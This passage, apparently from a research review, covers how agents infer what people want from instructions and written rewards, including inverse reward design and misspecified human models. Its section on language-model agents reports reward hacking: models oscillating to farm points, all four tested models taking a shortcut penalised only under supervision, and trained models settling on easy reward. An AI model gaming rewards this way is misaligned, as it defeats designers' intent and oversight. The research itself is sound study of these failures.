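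*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) applies this to database requests. A user who asks "What products do we sell?" might want a list of product names or the whole sales table. The program has a language model write many possible database queries, groups the ones that do the same thing and asks the user about the difference that would narrow the choice most. In an earlier collection of 2,459 conversations between users and database experts, 31.9% contained an instruction that needed clarifying.

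In a study with 12 people, PleaSQLarify helped users notice interpretations they hadn't anticipated. Similar questions could remind Alice of something she forgot, but only if the language model included it in the alternatives it generated.

Training a model to ask good questions requires another reward, which can also be flawed. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model when the answer to its question makes the user's hidden goal more probable. When the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model earned the reward without learning what to ask, so the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.

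### Do language models understand hints on their own?

People often give instructions to language models that have no separate program for tracking goals and probabilities, but these models may still infer what people mean. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. One person gave the clue "early winter" for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and other people's guesses averaged 76.

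The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 such problems, and gave the same problems to models available by spring 2025. The best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their guesses correlated with people's average guesses at more than 0.9, while small models did worse.

The researchers also used the models in an explicit Rational Speech Acts calculation. This clearly improved the clues the models gave, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy when guessing, possibly because a good model already interprets clues pragmatically and gains little from another round of pragmatic inference.

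The models' guesses varied less than people's did. That hardly affects the average guess, but an agent that has to decide whether to ask a question will ask too seldom if it underestimates its uncertainty. The game is also only indirect evidence about rewards, because the speaker wants to convey a number and the listener doesn't have to work out why she wants anything.

### Do language-model agents do what was intended?

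Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured behaviour instead of interpretation. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In five of the nine environments, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer intended. In Boat Race, for example, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles on a circuit, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

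GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same points repeatedly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model that reasons at length before each move, completed laps and earned about the maximum hidden reward. In another environment, where a shortcut is penalised only while a supervisor is present, all four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28 and a hidden reward of 13 in that environment.

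A model could sometimes earn high hidden reward through a misunderstanding. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

These results are weaker evidence of literal-mindedness than they may seem, because the prompts didn't state a goal that the models could take literally. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal so that the models wouldn't recognise the environments. In one test, they did tell Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that the Thinking model earned without being told.

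Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing instruction is not the main reason for the gap. But the test compares two different models, and the remaining difference could come from navigation skill rather than a tendency to pursue easy points. The 31-point improvement within one model shows more directly how much stating the goal plainly can help.

They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find an easy source of reward quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the intended behaviour.

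### When a language model writes the reward

A language model can also turn an instruction into a reward function for another agent. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, an early example, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the user's description of good behaviour and an account of what the agent had done, and asked whether they matched. The agent received a reward of one for "yes" and zero for "no".

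Kwon and colleagues ran one of their tests on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A user might want to reject any offer below 30%. One example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to judge new offers accurately, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points. The user didn't have to write any weights or features. Still, an agent trained this way maximises a reward based on GPT-3's judgement, and the researchers call the model a "proxy reward function".

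The same doubt applies to systems in which the language model writes the reward as code. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package and pushing it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revises its code using numerical scores, wrote a reward that the humanoid satisfied by throwing the package. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

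Lee and colleagues' own system breaks the instruction into steps. A language model that can process images scores each step from videos of the trained humanoid and describes what went wrong, and the system revises the reward accordingly. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting behaviour followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with a similar success rate. But another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the behaviour followed the instructions, so both the reward and its evaluation depend on what a model can judge from video.

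A written reward can also fail by making the task harder to learn. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents that otherwise get a reward only when they finish. In one task, the agent must cross a room through a gap in a strip of lava. Agents without extra rewards succeeded 64.4% of the time, while agents with the model's first attempt succeeded only 38.2% of the time. Revising the code after short training runs raised this to 54.4%.

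Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the code. Some code rewarded intermediate steps so often that the agent could collect rewards without finishing the task, and some handled the environment's information incorrectly. Revising the code sometimes helped a great deal when such faults could be diagnosed. In a task that requires finding a key and unlocking a door, the success rate was 2.3% without extra rewards and 97.6% after revision. But much of that benefit may come from telling the model about common faults. When the researchers gave the same warnings before the first attempt, none of six comparisons across three models showed a statistically reliable gain from revising.

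In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat generated rewards as hypotheses about which reward will help an agent learn a task whose success they can already measure. Their program copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly with a different reward and compares the results. The comparison was unreliable while the agent was still unskilled and became informative later. Unlike inverse reward design, this method can't discover that Alice wanted something other than that task.

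Inverse reward design needs a further change to handle a reward that a language model wrote. Suppose Alice says "get to the target quickly and keep off the grass", and the model writes a reward with a weight of −50 for lava. Alice didn't mention lava, so that weight reflects only what the model has learned about people in general, most of whom don't want their robots in lava. Rob should therefore use the weight to improve his prior and treat only Alice's sentence as evidence from her. This could be an advantage, because the original method leaves Rob's programmers to choose that prior.

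A program could also have the model write several rewards for the same sentence, as PleaSQLarify does with database queries. Rob would then know to ask Alice about the points where those rewards would send him along different routes. He wouldn't notice a mistake that all the rewards shared, so he wouldn't ask about it.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

An agent can fail Alice because it misunderstands her, or because its understanding has too little influence on what it does. The thrown package is an example of the second. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 in both their own system and their version of Eureka, and gave both the same instruction. In Eureka, GPT-5 wrote a reward that led to throwing. In their own system, GPT-5 watched videos of the humanoid's attempts and could report throwing as a failure to push gently. In both systems, the humanoid's controller had no access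 to the instruction and learned only from the reward, so GPT-5's understanding could help only where the code captured it.

A language model that chooses the actions itself doesn't have this gap between two programs, but it can still fail to act on information in its own reasoning. In one of the Boat Race runs, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and then kept doing so. An agent's answer about what the user wants is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

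CLIPS is designed to act on what it infers about a person's goal, because it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost given its beliefs about that goal. A language-model agent has no such formula, so whether it acts on what it has understood depends on its training. Çağatan and Zhao's experiments suggest that training on a flawed reward can make an agent better at earning that reward without bringing its behavior any closer to what the designer intended.

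## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong?

Every inference described so far depends on a model of how the person produced the evidence. If that model is wrong, the agent may do worse than if it had learned nothing, because it can become confident of something false. Cautious planning and follow-up questions then offer little protection, since the agent uses them only when it recognizes that it is uncertain.

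### What the inference takes for granted

Inverse reward design assumes that the agent knows which environment the designer had in mind. Alice was thinking of the map without lava when she wrote (1, 0, 0), but suppose Rob believes she was thinking of the later map, where he must choose between the short cut over lava and the detour. Her proxy would send him along the short cut there, so he concludes that she approves of it. With the six candidate rewards from before and β = 2, his probability that she dislikes lava falls from one third to about two in a billion. A worst-case planner that draws its candidates from this posterior will almost certainly draw none in which she dislikes lava, so it won't guard against that possibility.

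The opposite mistake, leaving out a map that Alice did consider, is usually milder because Rob just learns less. But if she accepted a poor route on one map to get a good route on another, and Rob knows only about the first map, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers the poor route.

Rob must also know which proxies Alice could have written. Suppose Alice did consider the map with the short cut, but her software has no setting for lava and requires dirt to have a higher weight than grass. Every reward she can write then sends Rob over the lava, so her choice is no evidence that she likes lava. If Rob thinks she could have picked any of the six proxies, he becomes as falsely certain as before. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning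 to Misspecification*, summarise that paper as showing that these errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

The softmax rule also assumes that the designer makes an independent random mistake in each proxy, so mistakes should cancel out over many proxies. Suppose Alice has confused the labels for grass and dirt, and writes a separate proxy for each of several maps. After one map, Rob is 88% sure, wrongly, that she prefers grass. After five, he puts the odds at 22,000 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave systematic errors to future work.

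Finally, the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this would probably fail in Lavaland if the agent saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue. The colours in their own illustration show how bad the failure could be. The target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and on a screen yellow is red plus green. For any weighted sum of the three colours,

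reward of yellow = reward of red + reward of green.

If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2, more than the target. Any weights that make the target better than grass give lava a positive reward. Rob would conclude that Alice wants him in the lava, even though her proxy was sensible and the map had no lava. An agent that considers too narrow a set of candidate rewards becomes confident and wrong, as happened with the simulated designers whose true reward was quadratic.

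### Literal and pedagogic people

People also differ in whether they are trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption about this is safer. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- A literal person simply pursues her objective.
- A literal robot infers the objective on the assumption that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic person chooses what to do so as to teach the literal robot her objective.
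- A pedagogic robot, which other researchers call pragmatic, assumes that the person is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination by grass or by pavement. It assumes that pavement is always allowed and has to infer whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

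Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone take the pavement. The literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, reasoning that a teacher would have walked on the grass if she could. To compare the pairings, we can give the robot a score of 1 minus the square of the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. The average scores are:

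| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order, apart from possible ties, in any common-payoff game, meaning any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U(H, R) for the payoff. Then

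U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so R₀ can do no better against H₁.
2. H₁ is by definition at least as good as H₀ when the robot is R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can do no better against H₀.

The person can teach imperfectly, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot than if she hadn't tried to teach. But the robot must respond perfectly to the person it assumes.

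Taking a teacher literally therefore never gives a lower payoff than treating a literal person as a teacher. This doesn't prove that robots should be literal, because the two mistakes involve different people, and part of the difference in payoff comes from the pedagogic person being a better teacher. Someone building a robot has to choose a literal or pedagogic robot (the table's columns) without knowing which kind of person it will work with (the rows). Compared with the literal robot, the pedagogic robot gains 0.06 with a pedagogic person and loses 0.08 with a literal one, so in this game it is the better choice if more than 60% of people teach. The theorem doesn't determine that threshold, which depends on the game.

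### The test on sixty people

For evidence about real people, Milli and Dragan reanalysed a 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 Mechanical Turk workers moved around small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned a bonus only for their own points. Others were told that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that their bonus would also count that person's points. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

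Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pedagogic robot guess the reward function from the routes. The pedagogic robot used a model that cognitive scientists had already fitted to this kind of behaviour, in which a teacher values both her own points and the literal robot's growing belief in the right answer. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with teachers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the pedagogic robot had no advantage with teachers, where it should have had one.

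The pedagogic robot outperformed the literal robot in simulations with people who followed the model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers departed from the model. Many of them behaved partly like literal people. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those playing for themselves, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

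This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal robot after a drop of that size. The teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and the literal robot was less affected by these too.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of the teacher did not improve the pedagogic robot's performance. They gave the robot a mixture in which people act on the literal model half the time and on the pedagogic model the other half. This mixture predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone.

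They show with a small example that a model can predict people better and still infer their goals worse. Suppose people want to reach either A or B, and can take the left, middle or right road. We observe nine trips. Of the three people going to A, two go left and one takes the middle road. Of the six going to B, two take the middle road and four go right. Two models agree about the people going to A but not about those going to B:

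| Chance that someone going to B takes the | Middle road | Right road |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine trips four times as probable as Model 2 does. But when we use the models to infer destinations, only the three trips on the middle road are in doubt. If we start with equal probabilities for A and B, Model 1 leaves them equal, and gives the three true destinations a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of two thirds, and the three destinations get 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

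Model 2 scores higher here because its error offsets an error in the prior. Two thirds of the travellers were going to B, but the prior probability was one half. With the correct prior, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. The example shows that correcting one part of a flawed model can make the whole worse, not that accuracy is harmful in itself. The prior over true rewards is always partly a guess, so nobody can rule out this problem by checking how well a model predicts what people do.

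### Written rewards and utterances

The theorem doesn't justify treating the advice to be literal as a reason to maximise a proxy reward as written, which is what sends Rob into the lava. A literal designer lists everything she cares about, while a pedagogic designer tunes her reward until a literal agent behaves well on the training map. The second step of the proof requires this tuning to improve the payoff, but it may do so only on that map. If lava appears later, a full list that included lava would protect a literal agent, while a shorter reward tuned without lava would not.

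The theorem fits better if we start one level up, with a literal designer who writes a reward that works in the training environment and a literal agent that uses inverse reward design. A pedagogic designer would also try to tell that agent about places outside the training environment. If Alice was only thinking about her own map, an agent that expected her to do this would read too much into her silence about lava, and this is the worst of the four pairings. On this reading, the theorem supports the restraint built into inverse reward design.

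With utterances, the evidence is mixed, since interpreting the mushroom guides pragmatically helped with their instructions but not with their descriptions.

The agent could instead infer how the person is communicating, rather than assume it in advance. This worked for the mushroom listener who inferred the guide's horizon, but Milli and Dragan's robot did not benefit from the mixture, perhaps because instructions look very different from descriptions, whereas a route chosen to teach can look much like one chosen to reach the goal. In either case, the agent can only choose among the ways of communicating that its programmers have listed.

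### How experts write rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that designers choose a proxy reward function by the behaviour it produces. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts at work and surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found trial-and-error design in all eight publications whose researchers described their process.

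Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world, where the agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, but 97% of the experts added something to it.

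For 53% of the final rewards, an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would not have done the intended task. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at each step. The expert had chosen these numbers by asking how good each situation was. Most of the others had too, with 83% describing a similar approach and only 30% mentioning that rewards add up over time.

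Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because the results confirm that a written reward is an unreliable statement of the task. The effect of layout supports the method strongly. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards were valid, but with food and water in opposite corners, only 47% were. We would expect this if the designers had the easier layouts in mind.

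Other details also conflict with the way the method models designers. The program placed food and water at random for each new agent, so the difficult layouts were part of the environment the experts were supposed to design for. An agent that treated this as the training environment would work out that the reward above leads to endless drinking and conclude that the expert wanted that. Most of the experts reasoned in the same way, so adding more designers would not average out the error. If people rate situations one at a time, their ratings may be better evidence of what they want than the behaviour those ratings produce. That reverses the central assumption of inverse reward design, at least for designers who haven't studied the resulting behaviour closely.

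The study also raises doubts about the agent model, the part of the inference that represents how the designer expects the agent to behave. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. In the same study, 22 experts tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward that an expert settled on by trial and error is therefore evidence about what worked with a particular algorithm and its settings. Rob would need to know the algorithm and settings to interpret the reward correctly.

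This was one small grid, and the researchers supplied the goal, but later work suggests that the difficulty also arises elsewhere. The practitioners who tuned Lunar Lander without the alignment score from Muslimani and colleagues also did poorly, and published rewards can fail too. For the humanoid walking and crawling tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers wrote two simple scripts, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scripts scored about as well as the high-scoring trained agents under the rewards supplied with the tasks.

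A designer who works by trial and error also learns as she goes. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four different rewards each. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume those people's behaviour stays fixed.

### How much harm does a small error do?

No model of people will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result where it does and one where it does not. In both, the learner sees demonstrations and picks the single reward that makes them most probable.

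The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like and would be likely to produce those demonstrations, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof changes the person's action probabilities only at the exact angles in the demonstrations. These are isolated points, so the change hardly affects the overall difference between person and model, but it can greatly affect the inference because all the evidence lies at those points. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

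The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

Here c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

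The researchers also collected landings from 10 people in Lunar Lander, where players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate these people. But the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, which is much easier to infer than everything a designer cares about.

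Skalse and Abate object to measuring error as a distance between weights. If one reward gives lava a weight of 0.01, another gives it −0.01, and no other feature matters, the two are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. Using this measure, they find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. For example, any lava weight fits Alice's proxy.

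The kind of error seems to matter more than its size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one in every environment. For these experts, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as their own behaviour does. Within limits, assuming the wrong rationality parameter only multiplies the reward by a constant, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This result doesn't cover a designer who forgets lava, because a reward that ignores lava isn't close to one that gives it −50.

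Mistaking one kind of irrationality for another can do much more damage. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed the softmax rule. The wrong assumption hurt the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of the grids, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the better one. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), as summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), assuming softmax with unlimited data leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best actions more often than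 any others. This condition holds for someone who makes random slips but not for someone who habitually overlooks something.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Instead of assuming a model of people's mistakes, an agent might try to learn their goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even if he knows what she would do in every possible situation, many pairs explain it equally well:

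- She is rational and wants R.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, always doing the worst thing for her goals, and wants −R.
- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She cares only about doing, at each moment, exactly what she does.

For any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

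Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. The last two explanations in the list contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Swapping R for −R and reversing the planner adds only a few symbols. A sensible account of a person must also include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd accounts.

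A poker player who holds a full house and decides to call illustrates the problem. She may want to win money and think her opponent probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Asking her may not reveal which goal she has, because people's accounts of their own values shift with things as slight as the order of the questions.

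The argument applies to written rewards too, because writing a reward is also behaviour. The likelihood used in inverse reward design contains β and w only as the product βw, so a designer with β = 2 who wants w and one with β = −2 who wants −w would write every proxy with the same probability. Rob's 88% confidence that Alice prefers dirt comes from both her proxy and the assumption that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and what mistakes they have made.

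In principle, Rob also needs a model of Alice to interpret what she says. "I prefer dirt" could come from someone who always says the opposite of what she means, and a complete description of Alice's behaviour already includes everything she would say. In practice, though, he can interpret her statement with a weaker assumption, that she means what she says and knows what she wants, whereas learning her preference from her walks requires a model of how she plans. She can also tell him which of her actions were mistakes, which he could learn from her walks only if he had a good theory of her errors.

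Few people would dispute that β is positive, but sensible observers can disagree about partial mistakes. If Alice gives lava a weight of zero, she may not care about lava or she may have forgotten it, and the proxy is the same either way. Inverse reward design assumes that she considered everything in the training environment and nothing outside it. But experts overlooked the far corners of a four-by-four grid, which suggests that designers can miss things in the training environment too.

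Schwarzer and colleagues propose getting the missing information from cases where the goal is already known. They train a network on examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward, without any model of how people plan. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The same could be done for written rewards, since Booth and colleagues' data already pair experts' reward functions with a known task. The labels would replace the normative assumption. But the method works only if people later make the same kinds of mistakes as in the examples, and Booth and colleagues' data can't show designers overlooking part of what they themselves want, because the experts were given the goal.
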